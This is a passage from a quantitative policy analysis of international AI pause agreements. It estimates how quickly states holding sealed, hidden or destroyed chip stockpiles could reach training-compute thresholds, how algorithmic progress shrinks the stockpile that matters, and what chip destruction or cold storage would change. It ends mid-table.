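China's stock is uncertain by more than a factor of four, but this shifts the date for reaching 5e26 FLOP by only a month and the date for 5e27 by three and a half months. Hidden chips also make little difference to a country that already has a large stockpile. Adding the 660,000 smuggled chips estimated by Epoch to the 1.1 million in the top row brings the 5e26 date forward by about two weeks.

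### Why ten times the chips saves only weeks

A stockpile of 10,000 chips running at their full rate would take 50 months to reach 5e26 FLOP. It would take 5 months with 100,000 chips, half a month with a million and a day and a half with ten million.

When x is more than two months, the state finishes bring-up before it reaches the target, and the accumulation formula gives a date of 3 + x months. With 10,000 chips, x makes up nearly all of the 53 months, so doubling the stockpile nearly halves the wait.

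When x is less than two months, the state reaches the target while it is still bringing chips into use. The date is then

1 + √(8x)

and ten times as many chips cut the time after the first month by √10, or about 3.2, instead of by ten. More chips mean that more start work each week, but each has had less time to run by the date in question. A million chips need two months after the first one, and ten million need 19 days, so the extra nine million save about six weeks. No number of chips brings the date below one month, because in the base case nothing runs before then.

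The pattern changes at 250,000 chips for 5e26 FLOP and at 2.5 million for 5e27. Increasing the stockpile from 10,000 to 100,000 chips brings the 5e26 date forward by 45 months, and increasing it to a million brings it forward another five. So an agreement that left a country with one million chips instead of ten million would give other governments six more weeks of warning, and one that left it with 100,000 would give them another five months.

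### Lower utilization and slower bring-up

The next table halves utilization to 20% and doubles bring-up time, to two months before the first chips run and eight more until the rest are in use. Each date is when a stockpile would reach 5e26 FLOP.

| Stockpile | Base case | Utilization halved | Bring-up doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 | 103 | 56 | 106 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 16 |
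| 1 million | 3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 10 million | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Halving utilization delays a state with 10,000 chips by more than four years, but a state with ten million chips by only about eight days. Doubling bring-up time adds only three months to the smaller stockpile's 53-month wait, but nearly doubles the wait for the larger one. The two changes cause about the same delay at roughly 170,000 chips.

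For a country with a million chips or more, then, how fast the chips come into use matters much more than how skilled its engineers are at training models. To reach 5e27 FLOP, a million chips would take as long as 100,000 do here. China's 1.8 million would take 8.6 months at 20% utilization instead of 5.8, a large enough difference to make the quality of Chinese chips worth knowing.

Doubling the bring-up time still assumes that chips come into use at a rate proportional to the size of the stockpile. In the base case, ten million chips come into use at 2.5 million a month, about 30 times the average pace at Colossus 2. That pace is conceivable only if the chips stayed in their own data halls. Ten million chips need between 8.5 and 12.3 GW for their computing equipment alone, and the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.1 GW in total. If crews had to install the chips from warehouses at 250,000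 a month, a stockpile of ten million would reach 5e26 FLOP no sooner than a stockpile of one million, and would reach 5e27 FLOP in month seven instead of month three.

### Fitting the work into one run

The dates so far count compute from every running chip, wherever it is. Training a single model requires the chips to work together, and accounting for this changes the results for large stockpiles more than anything in the sensitivity table.

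With a stockpile of ten million chips, the state would have 1.6 million running when its total compute passed 5e26 FLOP, only 19 days after the first was switched on. To train one model in that time, it would have to use all 1.6 million in a single run. If the state couldn't manage a larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, which used about 230,000 H100-equivalents, it would finish a 5e26 FLOP run after 3.6 months with a million chips and 3.2 months with ten million, a difference of only 12 days.

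The size of individual sites also limits a run. Colossus 2, the largest site, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI cautions that a company might not use a whole site as one cluster. Companies can link several sites for one run, though this is uncommon and nobody has shown it at the scale of the largest models. The largest Chinese site in Epoch's data is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, though Epoch may have missed larger sites outside the United States. A Chinese run that had to fit inside a site of that size would take nearly seven months to reach 5e26 FLOP, compared with two and a half months if it used the whole stock on Chinese soil.

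This problem affects the 5e27 column less if the figure represents a whole development effort, since a state can run experiments in parallel at different sites. A single run of that size looks out of reach for now, because it would take about 23 months on 230,000 H100-equivalents, and a run can usefully last only about nine months at the current pace of progress.

That limit also rules out the small stockpiles. Bring-up takes the equivalent of two of those months, which raises the number of chips needed to repeat Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP run within the limit from 58,000 to 76,000. For 5e27 FLOP, the minimum is 760,000. The 53 months for 10,000 chips is best read to mean that they could not reach 5e26 FLOP in one run. Even if slower research made runs of two and a half years worthwhile, the minimum for 5e26 FLOP would still be around 18,000 chips.

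### Which dates hold up

A country with a million or more working chips would reach 5e26 FLOP within about half a year under most of these assumptions. This is true at half the utilization with twice the bring-up time, anywhere in ChinaTalk's range for China, or if no run can exceed 230,000 H100-equivalents. It would take longer in the slow case, where a million warehoused chips take eight and a half months, or if the run had to fit inside one site of Zhangbei's size. A million chips sealed in place with the staff ready could reach the target in a month and a half.

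The date for 100,000 chips is much less certain. They would take eight months to reach the target in the base case, a little over six at 60% utilization, and 13 at half the base-case utilization. If the target were ten times larger, they would take 53 months. Even an inspector who knew the stockpile's exact size couldn't say whether the warning time was half a year or well over a year without knowing how well the engineers could use the chips.

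None of the precise dates for ten million chips are very reliable, because they depend on starting chips and joining them in one run at a scale nobody has tried. The step from one million to ten million still matters much less than the step before it, because bring-up takes time, whatever its exact length.

The result for 10,000 chips, the size at which detection becomes doubtful, depends almost entirely on the compute target. Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, concludes that governments can probably enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training a new model at Grok 4's scale would take well over that. But if a state had kept the weights of a strong model and only wanted to add 1e25 FLOP of post-training, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about four months,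 even at 10% of peak speed, without breaking any seals.

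## How does algorithmic progress shrink the stockpile that matters?

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could not repeat Grok 4's training run in any useful length of time, but the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls every year. Better model designs, training procedures and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. While inspectors keep chips sealed for ten years, the number a state would need to reach that capability keeps falling.

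After y years of an agreement, the smallest sufficient stockpile is

C / (g^y × r × (m − d − L/2))

where

- C is the compute that the target capability took when the agreement began;
- g is the algorithmic efficiency gain per year, so g^y is the total gain since then;
- r is the FLOP each running chip delivers per month, 1e21 in the base case;
- m is the deadline, in months after month zero;
- d and L are the delay before the first chips run and the length of bring-up, one month and four months in the base case.

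The term in brackets is the number of months of full-strength computing before the deadline, provided bring-up is finished by then. For a six-month deadline it equals three months, so each chip contributes 3e21 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 FLOP therefore takes about 167,000 chips on the day the agreement begins. The table shows how that number falls at three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Years since the agreement began | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year |
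|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167,000 | 167,000 | 167,000 |
| 1 | 111,000 | 56,000 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 74,000 | 19,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 49,000 | 6,200 | 770 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 690 | 21 |

Algorithmic progress may shrink the smallest sufficient stockpile before an agreement even begins. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP reflects the methods of mid-2025. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a model of the same capability would take about a quarter as much compute by October 2026, and the smallest sufficient stockpile would start at about 42,000 chips under an agreement signed that month. The table therefore applies to a capability that takes 5e26 FLOP to reach when the agreement begins, which would be somewhat beyond Grok 4's.

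### How fast methods have improved

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to image recognition. Training a program to match AlexNet, a landmark system, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than AlexNet's original training had in 2012, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

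*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard figure for language models. It found that the compute needed for a given score fell roughly 3x a year, halving about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from fitting a formula that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods, using over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this second assumption, the true rate could be much lower than estimated.

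Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and broader tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe, so k was estimated by comparing large and small models within each of three generations, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

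The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the oldest Llama generation gives 5x a year, the next gives 4x and the newest gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. If the comparison follows the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is 9x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line to training compute against release date, using only the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average that favours the better-documented levels is about 60x. These figures are less surprising given two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored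 higher with roughly a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to about 40x a year.

Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x per year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable, and that a few early models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result. Leaving out two of the suspected models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic accepted that catching up has been much faster than 3x a year, and forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall thirteenfold between September 2025 and September 2026. MIRI's author forecast a twentyfold fall, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

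| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7x | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6x | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | 9x | 1.3 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 1.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 0.7 |

The last column uses the same target and deadline as before. It assumes that progress continues at the measured rate under an agreement, which is doubtful.

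Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author guesses 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. But the review notes that the high figures look strange over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would mean that methods had become a million times more efficient, although the two models are built in broadly similar ways. The same doubt applies to the 21 chips in the first table. High rates seem believable for a year or two but much less so for five.

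### Catching up and moving ahead

The faster estimates mostly describe developers who repeat what another developer has already done. They know the goal is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use the leader's model to write training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an older language model, and used 3% of the compute.

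Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can train with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because nobody in 2012 trained models at today's scale, so researchers have to train small models with 2012 methods and extrapolate. Distillation doesn't help much at the frontier, because no stronger model exists to copy from.

The rate that applies to a breakout state depends on its goal. If the strongest models were deleted under the agreement and the state wants to recreate one, the catch-up rate is the better guide, at least for the first few years, because the state probably has old papers, old data and perhaps saved output from the deleted models. A state that wants a model more capable than any that has existed has to advance the frontier, so the slower estimates are more relevant. A state that already has the weights of a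 strong model can skip the training needed to catch up, so the catch-up rate doesn't apply to it.

The 16x to 60x figures are less alarming than they look because they are most likely to hold for capabilities that already exist. If an agreement permits current models but is meant to prevent the next generation, the main concern is frontier progress, for which central estimates range from 3x to 9x.

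### What a research ban could do to the rate

All of these rates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and trained ever larger models. An agreement would change both. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit only on training compute and expects models to keep improving through better data and algorithms.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and legal penalties. Training runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP could use only methods from a list that predates the agreement, so inspectors watching a run could flag anything newer.

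That leaves runs below 1e22 FLOP, which nobody monitors. MIRI describes this as a second gamble, that illicit research will never become good enough to produce superintelligence with so little compute. By the formula's logic, matching even a 5e26 FLOP model with less than 1e22 FLOP would require a 50,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That would take almost ten years at 3x a year, or about 27 at 1.5x. The gamble looks reasonable for about a decade if the ban works at all.

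Whether a state could make algorithmic progress with a small stockpile depends partly on how many chips the research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By these estimates, about half of the improvements would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100s, and about half if total FLOP had been limited to GPT-2's training compute. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test.

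Eight H100s is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Developing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took even less hardware. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips from 2016, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their experiments took about 4e19 FLOP, which a single H100 at the base-case rate would finish in a little over a day.

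These figures count only the experiments reported in the papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, both of which could take far more compute. The compute behind a typical improvement has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median in 2028 to be about 1,000 H100s and 1e24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit for any single run. Scarcity would probably push researchers towards ideas that take less compute to test, so a limit might slow progress less than the trend implies. DeepSeek's experience under American export controls supports that. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) notes that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

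### Gains that appear only at scale

A method invented on eight chips may still need thousands to be worth using. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies. They removed improvements one by one from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, gave less than 10x. Improvements they didn't test added less than another 10x, so the total at small scale was under 100x.

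Gundlach's team attributes most of the remainder to two changes that help more as training grows. The first was the switch from the LSTM, the earlier standard design, to the transformer, which needed 7.9 times less compute at a low level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher level. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. When the team extrapolates to the scale of 2023 models, these two changes make up 88% of the gains it could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

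Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found something similar on a small version of GPT-2. They got a combined gain of about 3.5x from three improvements that work at any size, compared with the 10x to 50x they attribute to methods that need large amounts of compute.

This is a basis for the slowest rate in the first table, since a gain of less than 100x over eleven years is at most 1.5x a year. If an agreement froze training at its current scale, developers would lose the growth in compute that made the methods with the largest gains effective, and the remaining progress might resemble this slower stream of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the growth of training budgets, about fourfold a year, explains more of the measured progress than the passage of time does.

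However, the LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, and the gains are extrapolated to 1e23, a million times larger. The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress, partly because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. Much of the work on data consists of filtering text, writing examples and building tasks, which needs people more than chips. A ban on algorithm research would have to cover this work too, and inspectors would find it hard to tell apart from ordinary publishing or software work.

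*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips, and reaches opposite answers under two assumptions. If research needs compute in general, the elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace the other) is about 2.6, so more researchers can largely make up for fewer chips. If research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute, training compute and human labour among the possible bottlenecks but does not settle which one limits progress.

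The pessimistic answer might matter less under an agreement than it does now. Large experiments have come to need more compute because the largest runs keep growing. If the largest run stayed at 5e26 FLOP for five years, a realistic test would stay the same size too. But a state whose big clusters are sealed couldn't run a test that large, so its secret researchers would collect ideas that work at small scale and have to guess which will work at a larger one.

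For a state that obeys the seals but not the research ban, algorithmic progress of 1.5x to 3x a year seems a fair range. The lower end fits an effective ban with small experiments, and the upper end fits a lax ban or an agreement that doesn't restrict research. AI systems could push the rate above that range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that algorithm research is largely intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early, and an agreement that lets people keep using strong models would also let a secret team use them as assistants.

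### Methods that are public but forbidden

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would let companies look for new methods but require them to publish what they find. An international consortium would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that this would build up a stock of forbidden methods, which a government could adopt almost at once after leaving the deal.

In the formula, a gain in efficiency has the same effect as a larger stockpile. If published but forbidden research advanced at only 1.5x a year for five years, a state that broke out would have 7.6 times as much effective compute on the first day, making its 100,000 chips equivalent to 760,000 running the permitted methods. At 3x a year, they would be equivalent to 24 million.

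Forethought's "~instantaneously" is probably too strong, because nobody could have tried the forbidden methods in a large run, where methods often fail. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A state would have to find out which methods work at scale during its first months, using chips it also wants for the main run. It would still save the years of research that produced the list of methods.

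Publication also helps the other side, because every government can estimate how much better the public methods are and recalculate the smallest sufficient stockpile each year. Under a full research ban, methods would probably improve less, but nobody outside a secret laboratory would know by how much. Negotiators would have to decide whether a probably smaller risk is worth being unable to measure it.

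Forethought suggests steering legal research towards methods that work only at large scale, so that small covert projects can't use them. It also suggests designing software that runs badly on any chips except those in approved data centres. The first idea would help against hidden clusters, but not against a government that unseals a million declared chips, which would get the full benefit of the large-scale methods. The second might restrain that government as well, but only if its sealed chips differ from the approved ones.

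### When undeclared chips are enough

Inspectors would probably notice a hidden data centre above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps only above 100,000 if a state tried hard to conceal it. Once the smallest sufficient stockpile falls below the number of chips that inspectors could miss, sealing the declared chips no longer prevents a state from reaching the target. The time until that happens is

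ln(N₀ / H) / ln g

where N₀ is the smallest sufficient stockpile at the start, here 167,000, and H is the number of chips that could stay hidden.

| Chips that could stay hidden | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 years | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 years | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The compute needed for the dangerous capability matters as much as detection does. If it started at 5e27 FLOP instead of 5e26, each date would move down one row, so 10,000 chips would be enough after 4.7 years with algorithmic progress of 3x a year. If it started at 5e25, 10,000 chips would be enough almost immediately.

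These dates are somewhat late for chips already running in secret, which get six months of computing before a six-month deadline instead of three. That brings the 10,000-chip crossing forward to about 5.2 years at 1.5x, 1.9 years at 3x and 1.2 years at 6x. A secret cluster might also run for longer than six months, since nobody would be counting the months. But a team working with a mixture of smuggled chips and no outside help could easily lose half its utilization, which would cancel the gain from the extra three months.

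Counting chips is still useful after the crossing because it keeps the number of possible offenders low. A state would also still need the improved methods, and developing them in secret takes people and time. But the agreement then depends on finding hidden sites and illicit researchers, while the seals on the declared chips protect against a state that wants to go much further than the target.

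### What a large stockpile still buys

A state with a million chips would still reach any target sooner than one with 10,000. The table applies the base case to a capability that required 5e26 FLOP at the start. After three years of progress at 3x a year, it requires 1.9e25 FLOP.

| Stockpile | Months to the target at the start | Months after three years at 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 | 4.8 |
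| 100,000 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 3 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The advantage of a million chips over 10,000 shrinks from more than four years to three and a half months. That lead could still decide whether other governments respond in time, but having only 10,000 chips no longer makes the training run infeasible.

The larger stockpile can also train a better model. In the six months after month zero, 10,000 chips deliver 3e25 FLOP and a million deliver 3e27. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a hundred times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 points. The frontier has recently risen by about 0.55 points a year, so the larger stockpile gives a lead of about 17 months at that pace. If the state could join only 230,000 chips in one run, the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, it would still have about 35 times the compute of the smaller cluster, which gives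 a lead of roughly a year. Both estimates are uncertain because k is uncertain.

It could also run a hundred times as many copies of the resulting model. That matters more now that many models reach their best scores by using more compute on each answer.

The crossing matters most if the danger is reaching a fixed capability, such as a model that can help design a virus. A hidden cluster that trains such a model creates that danger no matter how many chips other countries own. If the danger is that one country gains a lasting lead, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips is a weaker threat, because governments that detect it could unseal their own stockpiles and overtake it within a few months.

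The other common reply, that methods that help only at large scale are useless to a small cluster, has some force at 1,000 chips but less at 10,000. In the base case, 10,000 chips can put 3e25 FLOP into a training run. That is more than GPT-4's training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage appear at a billionth of that scale. Scale-dependent methods would protect the agreement only if their benefits began above about 3e25 FLOP, and no experiment in this literature comes close to testing whether they do.

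### How long an agreement could rely on sealed chips

Proposed agreements differ greatly in length. Finke recommends five years, which the parties could extend by two. Plan A runs from about 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. In Gan's worked example, the response window shrinks until the pause collapses after a little over a year and a half.

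Solving the crossing formula for the rate of algorithmic progress gives the fastest rate tolerable for each length, if a state could hide at most 10,000 chips.

| Length | Proposal | Highest rate that keeps 10,000 chips insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | Gan's worked example | 6x a year |
| 5 years | Finke | 1.75x |
| 7 years | Finke, with the extension | 1.5x |
| 10 years | Plan A | 1.3x |
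| 20 years | Scher and colleagues | 1.15x |

A short pause can hold even if algorithms improve at the central estimate for today's most capable models. A five-year pause would require methods to improve about as slowly as they did for image recognition in the 2010s. A twenty-year pause would require a research ban that limits secret progress to 15% a year. All the central estimates above exceed 15%, although the 2025 range from Ho and colleagues starts at 1x, or no progress.

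The table uses 5e26 FLOP as the danger line. If the true line is higher, the limits in every row loosen. With a line ten times as high, a ten-year agreement could tolerate algorithmic progress of 1.7x a year instead of 1.3x. Finke also proposes that a state should give four months' notice before it withdraws, a period based on the fastest large data-centre build so far. Notice helps against a state that intends to use its declared chips openly, but it gives no warning of a hidden cluster.

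Negotiators could make an agreement last longer by improving detection of small sites or by slowing algorithmic research. Suppose inspectors miss sites smaller than 10,000 chips and algorithms improve 3x a year. Learning to find sites of 1,000 chips would add 2.1 years, and cutting progress to 1.5x a year would add 4.3 years. Better detection would probably be easier to verify, because a government can test its methods on known sites, whereas the main evidence that a research ban is working is a lack of discoveries.

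## How would the first months differ if the chips had been destroyed?

If seals can't be relied on for a decade, an agreement could require destroying the chips instead. A state that broke out would then have only the chips the agreement let it keep, the chips that inspectors missed, and any new chips it could make or buy.

This example uses a country with two million H100-equivalents, slightly more than China has on its own soil. The country agrees to destroy 90% of them and openly keeps 200,000. Those stay sealed until month zero and then follow the base case. Inspectors miss another 100,000, which run in secret and need no bring-up. From the end of month six, factories supply 50,000 new chips a month. The last column shows what the country would have if all 1.9 million chips known to inspectors had been sealed instead, with the same hidden and new chips.

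| End of month | Kept (FLOP) | Missed (FLOP) | New (FLOP) | Total after destruction | Total if sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1e26 | 3e26 | 0 | 4e26 | 1.3e27 |
| 6 | 6e26 | 6e26 | 0 | 1.2e27 | 6.3e27 |
| 12 | 1.8e27 | 1.2e27 | 9e26 | 3.9e27 | 1.9e28 |

If 1.7 million chips had been destroyed, the country would reach 5e26 FLOP after 3.5 months instead of 2.1, giving other governments about six more weeks. The delay is much longer for 5e27 FLOP, which the country would reach after almost 14 months instead of a little over five.

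The hidden chips provide three-quarters of the training compute in the first three months. If inspectors had found them all, the country would have needed 5.5 months to reach 5e26 FLOP. New chips contribute nothing before month six and provide less than a quarter of the total even after a year.

### What a miscount leaves behind

The 90% example comes from an online exchange about a simple deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips. An advocate of the deal expected intelligence agencies to know the other side's total to within 5%, because companies wouldn't start hiding chips until late and their ordinary records would still exist. A critic replied that if inspectors want to destroy 90% of a stock but miss 5% of it, 15% survives instead of the intended 10%.

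The same counting error matters more when the cut is deeper:

| Share to be destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if inspectors miss 5% | Actual compared with intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 6 times |

The critic also doubted that anyone could count so accurately. Two public estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production, by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, differ by 50%, and China might not trust production records written by American companies. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, also gives little support to the 5% figure. Governments could narrow the range by showing each other evidence during the negotiations, as the advocate suggested.

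The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its Plan A would move existing chips to inspected sites, and it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most are in data centres too large to hide, and chip makers' customer records would lead inspectors to the rest. Missing 1.5% would leave 30,000 hidden chips in the example instead of 100,000.

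Smuggling makes this harder in China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide around a third, and possibly most, of China's AI compute. Some buyers use layers of shell companies, so the maker's records may end with a firm that never used the chips. If a third of the stock were smuggled, inspectors would have to find about 19 of every 20 smuggled chips to keep the overall error near 1.5%. They may be able to do this with access to Chinese data centres, since many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but not with sales records alone.

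### How quickly factories could replace the chips

Chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.5 million a month. At that rate, they would replace the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted at the end of that year in less than 14 months. If shipments kept growing as fast as new compute did in 2025, the monthly rate in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3.2 million. So if an agreement destroyed every existing chip but let factories keep making more, a stock of the same size would exist again within a year or so.

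If the factories instead kept running but made only other kinds of chip, they would have to start from new silicon wafers when they switched back. A leading-edge wafer typically spends around three months in the factory, and packaging, testing and assembly into servers add perhaps two more. Installation would take another month, so the first new chips would start running at the end of month six. These rough figures assume that designs, memory chips and packaging lines are ready.

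If m is the number of new chips that start work each month and D is the delay before the first ones do, the total at month t is

r × m × (t − D)² / 2

where r is the FLOP each running chip delivers per month. This is the formula for a warehoused stockpile that crews install at a fixed monthly rate, with production replacing installation. The curve therefore has the same shape and only starts later. The time to reach a target of C FLOP is

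D + √(2C / (r × m))

The table uses a six-month delay.

| New chips a month | Months to 5e26 FLOP | Months to 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 50,000 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 250,000 | 8 | 12 |
| 1.5 million | 6.8 | 8.6 |

If its chips had been destroyed, a state installing 250,000 new chips a month would reach 5e26 FLOP at the end of month eight. With a warehoused stockpile of a million chips, installed at the same pace, it would get there at the end of month three. Destroying the chips therefore adds five months, the difference between a six-month delay and a one-month delay. For 5e27 FLOP, it adds a little over four months.

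Destroying the chips causes a longer delay if production is slow. ChinaTalk puts total Chinese production at about 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Chinese makers produced all of those in two years, they averaged 38,000 a month. They probably make more now, so 50,000 a month is a reasonable guess. At that rate, China would need 10.5 months to reach 5e26 FLOP with new chips alone, compared with three months using a stockpile installed at 250,000 chips a month. Even then, the restart delay accounts for five of the 7.5 extra months.

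The delay could also be much shorter. If factories were still making AI chips for supervised data centres when the agreement broke down, a state that controlled the assembly lines could begin installing finished servers within weeks, and destroying the old chips would have gained almost no time.

Only a handful of factories can make leading AI chips, and the main ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would order these factories to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. A state that wanted unlicensed chips would have to expel the auditors, which would alert other governments months before the first new chip ran. A country with no factory of its own would need a supplier that was also willing to break the agreement.

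The delay would be much longer if governments also dismantled the factories. In a discussion of Plan A with the AI Futures Project, a critic proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the leading factories, the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and the equipment that makes those machines. The engineering teams would also disperse. The critic guessed that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the deal. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate a decade or more, though neither figure comes from a detailed model of rebuilding the industry. After a delay that long, the rate of production would hardly matter, since making 1.5 million chips a month instead of 50,000 would bring 5e26 FLOP forward by less than four months.

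### Cold storage in Plan A

Plan A keeps the factories running and adds chips throughout the 2030s. AI Futures Project set out the plan in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side puts its data centres where the other could destroy them. According to Forethought, the chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival country.

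In Forethought's reading, the threat doesn't cover the chips in cold storage, which would keep the pre-deal split of 80% American, 8% Chinese and 12% elsewhere. By 2040, all compute would be split much more evenly, with 35% American, 20% Chinese and 45% elsewhere, because other countries would have added data centres faster than America. If both sides carried out the threat, only the stored chips would survive, and China's compute would fall from roughly half of America's to a tenth.

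Forethought uses these ratios to question whether China would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own, which would do enormous damage to its economy. It would then face a rival with ten times its compute, and the American government might already have copied its best model's weights and methods to somewhere safe. If China did nothing, it would keep its data centres and have half as much compute as the United States. Carrying out the threat would be worthwhile only if China feared an uncontrolled AI more than an American lead.

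The United States would face the opposite incentive if China cheated, because carrying out the threat would improve its relative position. The threat is therefore more believable when the country with more chips in storage makes it. Splitting the stored chips in the same proportions as the current data centres would remove this difference, but the United States would have to give up a large advantage.

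Forethought also argues that destroying data centres would not be enough, because the cheating country could rebuild quickly unless its factories were destroyed too. In the scenario's later years, robots could rebuild the factories, so the robots would also have to be destroyed. By then, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought expects far stronger resistance to this than to the American export controls on Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia managed to get removed.

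Its preferred alternative is to stop adding hardware and let methods improve slowly. Governments that begin this way can add chips later, but would find it very hard to give up chips if they began with them.

### When both sides break out

If only one state breaks out, the time it takes to reach its target matters most, because that is how long others have to respond. If both sides break out on the same day, each cares more about its lead over the other, which depends on the ratio of their stocks.

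The table shows the base case for three ways of dividing chips. The first two assume an arbitrary total of ten million H100-equivalents worldwide. The third is the second with 90% of the chips destroyed.

| Split | American chips | Chinese chips | Months to 5e26 FLOP (US / China) | Months to 5e27 FLOP (US / China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
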